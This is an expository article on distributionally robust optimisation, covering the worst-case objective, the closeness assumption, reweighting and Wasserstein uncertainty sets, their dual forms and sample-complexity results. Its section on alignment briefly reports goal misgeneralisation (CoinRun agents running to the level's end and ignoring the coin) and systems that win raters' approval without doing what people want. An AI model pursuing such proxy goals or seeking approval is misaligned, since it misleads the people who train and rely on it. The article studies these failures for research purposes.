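# Robust optimisation over a set of environments: worst-case risk and the closeness assumption

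## The worst-case objective and the closeness assumption

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model, or chooses a decision, to do as well as possible under the worst probability distribution in a chosen set. Ordinary training assumes that data will follow the same distribution in use as in training, but often they do not. For example, a model that did well in tests may make more mistakes after a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender opens branches in a poorer region. DRO allows for such changes within limits that the designer sets beforehand, so its practical value depends on whether real changes stay within those limits.

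### The objective and its guarantee

An environment is one set of conditions under which data arise. A probability distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ represents environment $e$. The risk of a model in an environment is its expected loss there. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ that scores each prediction against the true outcome,

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

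If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the training examples. When the examples come from several environments, each environment's weight is proportional to its number of examples, so a rare environment has little weight.

DRO ignores those proportions and looks at the environment where the model does worst:

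$$\min_\theta \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} R_e(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the uncertainty set, the set of environments over which the designer takes the worst case. Some papers call it an ambiguity set or a perturbation set. The inner maximum is the model's worst-case risk. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, point out that no model can generalise to arbitrary environments, so the choice of set encodes assumptions about which environments might occur. Any classifier is wrong on some input-label pair, and a distribution that produces only that pair gives it an error rate of 100%. If the set contained all distributions, every classifier would therefore have the same worst-case risk, and the objective could not rank them.

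The guarantee takes one line. If the deployment distribution $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, then

$$R_Q(\theta) \le \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} R_e(\theta).$$

This bound follows from the definition of a maximum and holds for any model, however it was trained. DRO minimises the right-hand side. The premise that $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ is the closeness assumption, and applied papers state it openly. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) bases its method on the assumption that the true distribution lies within the set, and *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) offers protection "whenever the true test distribution belongs to" it. Even when the premise holds, the guarantee concerns an average, so a model with a risk of 0.20 may be wrong on every member of a small group of people.

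An invented example shows how much the result depends on the set of environments. In the training data, 90% of the examples come from environment 1 and 10% from environment 2. Two models have the following risks in three environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average on the 90/10 mix | Worst of 1 and 2 | Environment 3 | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
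| Model B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

ERM selects model A, with an average risk of 0.085 against 0.155. DRO over the first two environments selects model B, with a worst-case risk of 0.20 against 0.40. Which model is better depends on the deployment mix. If deployment has the same 90/10 mix as training, model B has nearly twice the risk of model A. If environment 2 supplies a share $p$ of the cases, model A's risk is $0.05 + 0.35p$ and model B's is $0.15 + 0.05p$, so model B is better only when $p$ exceeds one third. A designer who is sure that $p$ will never exceed 30% can put that limit into the uncertainty set, and DRO then selects model A, with a worst-case risk of 0.155 against 0.165.

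If environment 3 is added to the set, model B's worst-case risk rises to 0.60 while model A's stays at 0.40, so DRO selects model A, even though the models and training data have not changed. A designer who left environment 3 out, chose model B and then deployed it in environment 3 would face three times the guaranteed risk of 0.20. The inequality behind the guarantee would still be true, but its premise would not hold for that deployment.

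*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the set has to be large to capture real test distributions, but that a large set makes DRO too pessimistic. According to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a model may underfit the data if the set is too broad, while a set that is too narrow misses meaningful variation. The same paper describes designing useful sets for real prediction tasks as an open problem.

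### Two uses of a ball around the data

Many uncertainty sets are balls, meaning that they contain every distribution within some distance (the radius) of the training distribution. A ball defined by an f-divergence contains reweighted versions of the training data, while one defined by a Wasserstein distance contains versions in which the data points have moved.

One purpose of the ball is to guard against sampling error. Even if nothing changes between training and deployment, a finite sample differs from the distribution that produced it, just as a hundred tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly fifty heads. A model that fits the accidents of its sample will do worse on new data. A ball wide enough to contain the true distribution guards against this, and its radius can shrink as the sample grows and gets closer to that distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally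 Robust Optimization*, note that when the radius decays to zero and the sample converges to the true distribution, the problem becomes ordinary minimisation of expected loss. For linear models, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough, where $n$ is the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data permits a radius one tenth the size.

The other purpose is to cover a change between training and deployment. More training data do not help here, because they only describe the training environment more exactly. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, write that the radius then depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk as well as on the sample size, and that choosing it well is "not purely a statistical problem". Outside information can sometimes help in choosing the set. In one of their portfolio problems, the set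 allows larger changes to past returns where option prices show that traders expect large price swings. Few prediction problems have a market forecast like this to draw on.

Much of the theory concerns the first purpose. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing bounds on how well DRO generalises require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting. Such bounds give no guarantee for the hospital with the new scanner. When a shift lasts, the radius has to stay above zero, and even then a small radius may leave the deployment distribution outside the ball.

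DRO is also distinct from robust statistics, an older field that deals with errors that entered the data before training, such as faulty measurements. DRO instead guards against changes that come after training. Blanchet and colleagues explain that this difference makes robust statistics optimistic and DRO pessimistic. A robust statistician may therefore discount an outlier as an error, while DRO may give the same outlier extra weight because similar data could appear in deployment.

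### Kinds of change

A distance alone does not determine whether a deployment environment is in the set, because environments can differ in more than one way. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from demographic information whether a person has a job. When trained on data from West Virginia, the model is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and several things could explain the drop.

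Maryland may have more people from the demographic groups that were hard to predict in West Virginia. This is covariate shift, or X-shift, in which the inputs or their proportions change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If the two states share demographic groups, an analyst can reweight the West Virginian records to resemble Maryland's population and retrain the model.

Alternatively, people with the same recorded demographics may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. This is conditional shift, or Y|X-shift. Reweighting cannot correct it, so the analyst needs labelled data from Maryland or a new variable that accounts for the difference. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement, behaviour and unrecorded factors among the causes. Y|X-shift also arises easily when the outcome causes the input. For example, influenza causes coughs, and a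 cough is much more likely to be caused by influenza during an epidemic than in the summer.

Maryland may also have people whose demographics did not occur in the West Virginian data. These people lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region of possible data where that distribution has positive probability. This is an extreme form of X-shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. People do this easily, but the classifier may not. We cannot tell from the training data whether the relation of outcome to input has changed outside the support, so Cai and colleagues compare the relations in the two environments only on inputs that both share.

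The most common kind of shift seems to depend on the field. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that shifts in the inputs (X-shifts) are prevalent in computer vision, where people label images consistently, and that shifts in the relation of outcome to input (Y|X-shifts) are prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. This matters for the closeness assumption because each way of constructing the set includes some shifts and excludes others, so a deployment environment may be close to the training data by one measure and still lie outside the set. A set of reweighted training examples contains no inputs from outside the training support, however large its radius. Krueger and colleagues note that when only one training environment is available, researchers commonly let the inputs vary but hold the relation of outcome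 to input fixed, which excludes Y|X-shifts. Group DRO, which takes the worst case over mixtures of several labelled groups of training data, can cover either kind of shift if it already occurs between the groups.

### Origins of the method

The worst-case rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) defines a minimax solution as a decision rule whose maximum risk, over all the distributions under consideration, is no higher than that of any other rule. Wald thought such a solution generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior probabilities for those distributions. The book also treats the decision as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the rule and the other picks the distribution. Under general conditions, a minimax solution also minimises the average risk under a "least favourable" set of weights on the distributions. In the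 two-environment example above, those weights fall entirely on environment 2, where model B is better. According to the University of St Andrews biography, the principle already appeared in Wald's first paper on decision theory, and opinions differ on how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

Herbert Scarf's 1958 RAND study, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, is about a buyer who must order stock before knowing the demand for it, and who knows only the mean and variance of the demand distribution. The solution is the order that maximises the lowest expected profit possible under any distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, regard this as arguably the first use of distributionally robust optimisation.

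In 1973 the operations researcher Allen Soyster proposed a harsher version, which drops probabilities altogether and plans for the worst value that each unknown quantity could take. This became robust optimisation, which Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and others revived in the late 1990s. Its plans can be very cautious, because it treats every value in the set alike, however improbable. DRO sits between robust optimisation and ordinary planning with a known distribution. As Rahimian and Mehrotra explain, DRO becomes the ordinary problem if its set contains only the true distribution, and robust optimisation if its set contains every distribution on the same support. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye gave DRO its present name in 2010.

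Early sets of distributions, like Scarf's, fixed only a few summary statistics such as the mean. Very different distributions can share those statistics, so the sets always included implausible ones. From 2013 researchers turned to balls of distributions around the observed data, which can be made as small as the evidence allows. Blanchet and colleagues show that several techniques machine learning already used against overfitting, including ridge regression and LASSO, are distributionally robust in a precise sense.

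Another argument for guarding against the worst distribution is psychological. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Economists have built theories of choice on this preference, and Kuhn and colleagues cite it in support of DRO. The preference is evidence about what people want from a decision rule, but it doesn't show whether a particular uncertainty set contains the conditions of deployment.

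### Why alignment researchers take an interest

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) warn that a system aligned under its training distribution may not remain aligned in deployment. One such failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training, and often ignored the coin once researchers moved it.

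Ji and colleagues present DRO, with the same maximum over risks as above, as one of several training methods that combine data from different distributions and are intended to stop the model relying on accidental regularities. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it in the same role. The closeness assumption shows what the method would need to help. If the coin lies at the end of the level in every environment in the set, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the end have the same risk everywhere, and DRO does not favour either. The set must contain a level with the coin somewhere else. A similar difficulty arises when a system learns from human ratings. Ji and colleagues note that during training a system that does what people want can be indistinguishable from one that merely wins their approval. To separate them, the set would have to include situations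 in which the raters are wrong, and the loss would have to reflect the error.

AI systems can also change their own environment. A recommendation algorithm, for instance, may alter its users' tastes and so change the data it later receives. Ji and colleagues call this auto-induced distribution shift. The deployment distribution then depends on which model the designer chooses, but the standard objective compares all models over one fixed set of distributions. The guarantee holds only if that set contains the distribution that the chosen model brings about.

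## Theory: sets made by reweighting the training data

We can picture a new environment simply by keeping the training examples and changing how often each kind occurs. For example, if 10% of the patients in a hospital's training data are elderly, we can ask how the model would do if 40% were. An f-divergence ball contains every distribution that such reweighting can produce, up to a limit on the total change.

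### The divergence and the ball

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ another distribution that gives no probability to anything impossible under $P$. The likelihood ratio $L = dQ/dP$ tells us how many times more common each data point is under $Q$ than under $P$. In the hospital example, $L$ is 4 for elderly patients and 2/3 for the rest. An f-divergence is the average of a penalty on this ratio:

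$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f(L)\right].$$

The function $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, so the divergence is zero when nothing changes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, and the chi-square divergence uses $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$. The change from 10% to 40% elderly patients has a KL divergence of 0.31 and a chi-square divergence of 0.5. Both divergences belong to the Cressie–Read family with parameter $k$. Chi-square is the case $k=2$, and KL is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. A higher $k$ penalises large ratios more heavily and so gives a smaller ball.

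The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\|P) \le \rho$. Its members are reweightings because a model's risk under $Q$ equals a weighted average of its losses under $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell].$$

With $n$ training examples, $Q$ is a list of $n$ weights that add up to one, and the ratio for each example is $n$ times its weight. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) points out that the worst weights depend on the losses, so they can change whenever the model does.

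*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) shows that, for small radii, the balls for different choices of $f$ agree closely once we divide each radius by $f''(1)$, which is 1 for both divergences above. But Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) show in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* that KL balls can raise the probability of rare events much more than chi-square balls can. At a radius of 0.09, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of about 0.04% in the chi-square ball and about 1.1% in the KL ball.

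### A worked example with four losses

Suppose a model has losses of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on four training examples. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.5. The table gives the worst weights in chi-square balls of increasing radius.

| Radius | Worst weights | Worst-case risk | Mean + √(2 × radius × variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
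| 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.71 |
| 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 4.16 |

At radius 0.09, the likelihood ratios are 0.4, 1, 1 and 1.6. The divergence is the average of $(L-1)^2/2$, which is $(0.18+0+0+0.18)/4 = 0.09$, equal to the radius. The worst-case risk is $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4\times 2 = 1.3$.

The formula in the last column comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since the ratios average to 1, reweighting raises the risk by the average of $(L-1)(\ell-\bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. This cannot exceed the standard deviation of $L$ times the standard deviation of the losses, and the radius limits the first of these to $\sqrt{2\rho}$. Therefore

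$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The two sides are equal as long as none of the maximising weights is negative. In the example, this holds up to a radius of 0.25, where the first weight reaches zero. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula without the 2, because it defines chi-square with $f(t)=(t-1)^2$. A radius of 0.18 in that paper corresponds to 0.09 here.

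The formula also implies that DRO can select a model with a higher mean loss if its losses vary less across examples. If a second model has a loss of 1.1 on all four examples, ERM selects the first model, whose mean loss is 1. But the second model's losses have no variance, so its worst-case risk is 1.1 at every radius, and DRO selects it once the radius exceeds 0.01.

### What reweighting cannot reach

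At a radius of 1.5 or more, all the weight is on the example with a loss of 2, and the worst-case risk stops rising. The model might have a loss of 50 on a patient unlike anyone in the training data, but no weighting of the four examples includes that patient. Blanchet and colleagues define the divergence as infinite for any distribution that puts probability where the training distribution has none, so even a small share of deployment cases outside the training support violates the closeness assumption.

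Taken literally, the ball around the sample excludes almost every real deployment, because hardly any future patient will repeat a training record exactly. The guarantee applies to the ball around the distribution that produced the sample, and the sample is used only to estimate the worst-case risk over that ball. If the training population included people with a temperature of 38.2°C, this second ball covers them even if none were in the sample, but it does not cover images from a scanner that the hospital bought after the training data were collected.

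Some newer sets combine reweighting with artificially altered examples, so they include distributions that extend outside the support of the training data. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) gives the first statistical guarantees for these sets, but only for classification.

### The dual form and the worst fraction of losses

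Finding the worst weights for a million examples looks like a problem with a million unknowns. The dual form reduces it to two. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the following result, which they credit to Ben-Tal and colleagues and to Shapiro:

$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] + \lambda\rho + \eta \right\},$$

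where $f^*(s) = \max_t\{st - f(t)\}$. The number $\lambda$ acts as a price on divergence, and $\eta$ enforces the rule that the weights add up to one. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, we can minimise over the parameters, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together as a single convex problem.

For chi-square, solving for $\lambda$ leaves

$$\min_\eta \left\{ \sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]} + \eta \right\},$$

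where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Here $\eta$ is a threshold. Examples with losses below it get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their excess. In the four-loss example at radius 0.09, the best $\eta$ is $-2/3$, so all four examples count. Their excesses are 2/3, 5/3, 5/3 and 8/3, which gives the weights 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4. At radius 0.5 the threshold has risen to $2/3$, and the example with zero loss drops out.

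As $k$ grows without limit, the Cressie–Read dual approaches a simpler measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell-\eta)_+\right] + \eta \right\},$$

which is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses. In the example, the worst half of the losses are 1 and 2, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 1.5. The corresponding uncertainty set has no penalty on ratios up to $1/\alpha$ and forbids larger ones.

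### Protection for groups that nobody has labelled

A distribution satisfies that cap on the ratios exactly when it describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. If CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.3, then every group that makes up at least 10% of the population has an average loss of at most 0.3. Computing this bound doesn't require knowing who is in each group, which matters where the law or privacy concerns keep group membership out of the data, as with race in most American loan applications.

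For other divergences, Duchi and Namkoong say that the exact relation between radius and group size is hard to establish. For chi-square, however, a bound in one direction is easy. A subpopulation with share $\alpha$ has ratios of at most $1/\alpha$, so its divergence is at most $(1/\alpha - 1)/2$. A radius of 4.5 therefore covers every group of at least 10%, while covering every group of at least 1% takes a radius of 49.5.

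Duchi and Namkoong also prove that DRO can find the best compromise between hidden groups. Their simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose 90% of people come from a group with mean 0 and 10% from a group with mean 10, both with variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. ERM estimates 1, the overall mean. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the CVaR estimate moves to 5, halfway between the two group means, without group labels. The minority's expected loss falls from 41 to 13, but the majority's rises from 1 to 13, and the average loss rises from 5 to 13.

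This trade-off arises because no single number is best for both groups. When one model is best everywhere, there may be no trade-off. Duchi and Namkoong show that in a correctly specified linear regression with symmetric, single-peaked noise, the true coefficients minimise both the average and the worst-case risk. Even then, the robust method may estimate those coefficients less precisely from a finite sample.

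They trained classifiers on handwritten digits with a small share of typed ones mixed in, and compared ERM with robust training over a chi-square ball of radius 50. When 1.67% of the training images were typed, robust training reduced the error on typed digits from 5.07% to 3.82%, and on typed nines from 9.35% to 4.13%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across the radii they tried.

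The same test shows the support limit. With no typed digits in training, DRO reduced the error on them only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and it increased the error on typed sixes. Adding about sixty typed images to ordinary training helped much more than using DRO with a large radius, and reduced the error to 12.14%.

Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose $f$ and the radius as an open question. One of their suggestions is to sort the training examples by outcome, split them into five groups, and choose the settings whose model does best on its worst held-out group. This uses variation within the training data as a stand-in for future change, though the two are not guaranteed to be alike.

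### Why the ball does not change the best classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that with 0-1 loss, where risk is the error rate, a classifier with a lower ordinary error also has a lower worst-case error over any f-divergence ball, unless both worst-case errors are 100%. This is a serious problem for classification, because the classifier that minimises ordinary error already minimises worst-case error.

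The reason is that all mistakes have the same loss. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $p$ of the training distribution. To raise its error to $q$ with the least divergence, we multiply the weight of every mistake by $q/p$ and the weight of every correct answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The worst-case error is the largest $q$ that the radius permits, so it depends on $p$ and on nothing else about the classifier. For chi-square, Aigner-Horev and colleagues give it explicitly:

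$$q = p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

up to $p = 1/(1+2\rho)$, after which $q$ is 1. This is the mean-plus-variance formula again, because a 0-1 loss with mean $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. At a radius of 0.09, an ordinary error of 5% becomes 14.2% and one of 10% becomes 22.7%.

A radius of 4.5 covers every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. If a classifier has an error of 10% or more, the examples it gets wrong are such a group, so its worst-case error is 100%. This bound is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a classifier with 10% error from one with 40% error.

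In the two-environment example from the previous section, model B makes half as many mistakes as model A in environment 2. But if the risks are error rates, model B does not have a lower worst-case risk than model A over any f-divergence ball around the mixed data, because model A has the lower average error.

In practice, programmers train classifiers with a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that robust training with such a loss can still arrive at the best classifier for the training distribution if data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any function. With finite data and a limited model, any solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily and so makes the model more sensitive to outliers. In regression, where training and testing usually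 use the same loss, the steeper loss can provide real robustness, but outliers are still a danger.

The digit results do not contradict the theorem. Duchi and Namkoong trained with a logistic loss and a limited model, so the weights could change the classifier. They measured its error on one population, typed digits, not on the worst population in the ball. DRO can help in a particular environment in this way, but the theorem means that a lower worst-case error rate cannot be the reason to prefer it to the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

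### Restricting the weights to groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the ball letting every example have its own weight. They propose sorting the examples into groups and giving all members of a group the same weight. The designer chooses the groups, for instance by class, or by the time and place of collection. This assumes that the groups' shares may change but the data within each group will not.

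When the chi-square ball is small, the worst-case risk is the average risk plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the risk between groups. In the two-environment example, that standard deviation is 0.105 for model A and 0.015 for model B. Model B has the lower worst-case risk once the radius $\rho$ exceeds about 0.30, where environment 2 can make up a third of the cases. Restricting the weights makes the set smaller and the choice of model more sensible.

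Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on linear classifiers in twelve combinations of dataset and grouping, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. The grouped method had a lower worst-case error over changes in group shares than ERM in eleven of them. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by class, for example, this error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the unrestricted ball and 22.5% for the grouped method. Ordinary error on the same dataset was higher with the grouped method (19.3%) than with ERM (14.3%), as it was in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The test used the same kind of shift that the grouped method is designed for, so the results show that the method achieves its aim, but not that real shifts follow the chosen groups.

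### Restricting the weights to inputs

Another restriction lets the weights depend only on the inputs, so that the ball covers X-shift but excludes Y|X-shift. The balls above are joint balls, whose weights can depend on both input and outcome. Suppose half the patients with a certain medical record recover. A large enough joint ball contains a population in which hardly any of them do, because its weights can favour those who don't recover. An input-only ball contains populations in which the record is more common, but the recovery rate among patients with that record is always one half.

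Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, argue that joint balls are often too cautious because they give weight to points whose loss is high only because of noise in the outcome. Their version of CVaR first averages the loss over the possible outcomes at each input and then averages over the worst fraction of inputs. They illustrate the difference by fitting a line through the origin to data in which $Y=|X|$, with a lot of noise added when $X$ is positive and none when it is negative. About 15% of the points have negative $X$. ERM picks a slope of 1, which fits the majority but has an average error of 1 on the minority. The joint method gives weight mostly to noisy points in the majority, which no line could predict, and so overestimates the risk. The input-only method gives weight to the minority and picks a slope near 0, which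 has similar errors on both groups.

This restriction also weakens the result of Hu and colleagues, since the weights can no longer differ between mistakes and correct answers at the same input. But the restriction makes no difference when the input fully determines the outcome, as it nearly does for images with unambiguous labels, because the joint and input-only versions of CVaR are then equal.

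Input-only sets are harder to estimate. Most inputs occur only once in the data, so the average loss at an input has to be estimated from nearby inputs, assuming that similar inputs have similar risks. Duchi and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks at best as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples and $d$ input variables. With nine variables, halving this bound takes about a thousand times as much data. In their simulations, however, the input-only method beat both ERM and the joint method once there were more than 1,000 examples, even with 50 variables.

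The restriction is also unsafe where important variables are missing from the data. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location may affect reoffending without being recorded, and an input-only ball excludes the Y|X-shifts that result. They therefore add a setting for how much unrecorded variables could change the expected loss at an input. Setting it to zero gives the input-only method, and increasing it brings the method closer to the joint one. The designer cannot determine the right value from the data and needs outside knowledge to choose it.

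### How much data the estimate needs

The guarantee concerns the ball around the true training distribution, so we also need to know how well a sample estimates the worst-case risk. For bounded losses and the Cressie–Read family, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess worst-case risk of the trained model shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k_* = k/(k-1)$. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for chi-square and $n^{-1/3}$ for the larger balls with $k=1.5$, so halving the error takes four times as much data in the first case and eight times as much in the second. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in general, because the worst case may depend on events that a small sample rarely contains. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) extends the matching upper and lower bounds to other divergences,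 including KL and CVaR.

These bounds on trained models require a finite set of functions that approximates every loss function in the model class at every input. Some very simple classes have no such set. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give the example of classifiers that label the points inside an interval as 1 and the rest as 0. Any two different classifiers of this kind label some point differently, and their 0-1 losses at that point differ by 1, so no finite set of functions can closely approximate all the losses.

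Zhou and Liu instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs on a sample. They obtain an excess risk of order $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$. For chi-square this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Their bounds for linear classifiers, kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer still use the older approximation argument. In their simulations with linear classifiers, the error fell faster with more data when $k$ was higher, and the gap between training and test risk grew with the number of input variables.

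That slower rate seems to come from the method of proof. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that for 0-1 loss with chi-square, the number of examples needed for an excess worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for the interval classifiers too. Ordinary training achieves this rate, as expected from Hu and colleagues' theorem.

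When a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon$ for ordinary learning but still as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for robust learning, because even a small radius greatly magnifies rare mistakes. At a radius of 0.5, a classifier needs an ordinary error of about 0.01% to have a worst-case error of 1%.

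## Theory: sets made by moving the training data

If a hospital buys a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, reweighting the old images can't produce the new ones, but moving each old image a short distance can. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution we can produce by moving the training data no more than a set distance on average.

### The distance and the ball

The usual picture is of someone reshaping one pile of earth into another. Each shovelful costs its weight times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do the whole job. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the type-$p$ distance between distributions $Q$ and $P$ as

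$$W_p(Q,P)=\left(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\left[\|z-z'\|^p\right]\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, which lists how much probability moves from each point $z'$ of $P$ to each point $z$ of $Q$. When $p=1$, $W_p(Q,P)$ is the smallest average distance moved under any plan. The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(Q,P)\le\rho$.

Suppose the new scanner adds 0.3 to every reading. The type-1 distance between the old and new readings is 0.3. Adding 30 to 1% of the readings also gives a distance of 0.3, so a ball of that radius contains both changes. An f-divergence ball contains neither if the new readings never occurred in training.

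Changes in proportions can produce large distances, however. In the previous section, the share of elderly patients rose from 10% to 40%, a KL divergence of only 0.31. If the elderly are 75 years old and everyone else is 45, we have to move 30% of the patients by 30 years, so the type-1 distance is 9 years. A ball that large also contains a population in which every patient is 9 years older than in the training data.

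An f-divergence ball around the sample excludes almost every real deployment, as the previous section explained, but a Wasserstein ball around it contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, point out that with a suitable radius the Wasserstein ball is a confidence set, meaning that it contains the true distribution with a chosen probability.

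### The dual: a price per unit of distance

As with reweighting, a dual form turns the search over distributions into a much smaller problem. For training points $z_1,\dots,z_n$, Kuhn and colleagues give

$$\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{z}\left[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^p\right]\right\}.$$

An imaginary adversary moves each training point to wherever the loss is highest after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance moved (or of distance to the power $p$). When $\lambda$ is small, the points move so far that their total movement exceeds the limit, while a large $\lambda$ keeps them in place. The best $\lambda$ balances these two effects.

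An example from Kuhn and colleagues has a single training point at 0 and a loss of $\max\{0,z-1\}$, which is zero until $z$ passes 1. Data can take any value up to 2. In a type-1 ball of radius 0.1, the adversary moves 5% of the probability to 2, where the loss is 1, so the worst-case risk is 0.05. The dual formula gives the same value. With a penalty of one half per unit of distance, moving to 2 adds 1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 1, for a net gain of zero, which leaves $0.5\times 0.1=0.05$. The table compares other sets for the same example.

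| Set | What the set limits | Worst case | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 ball, radius 0.1 | Average distance | 5% of the probability moves to 2 | 0.05 |
| Type-2 ball, radius 0.1 | Root-mean-square distance | 0.25% moves to 2 | 0.0025 |
| Type-∞ ball, radius 0.1 | Largest distance | Nothing moves beyond 0.1 | 0 |
| Any f-divergence ball | Change in weights | Nothing moves | 0 |

If we drop the upper limit of 2, the type-1 worst case rises towards 0.1. The adversary approaches this value by moving less and less probability further and further away, but no distribution reaches it. Kuhn and colleagues count this sensitivity to rare and distant events, or "black swans", as an advantage over KL balls. It also means that the worst-case risk can double depending on which data the designer says are possible.

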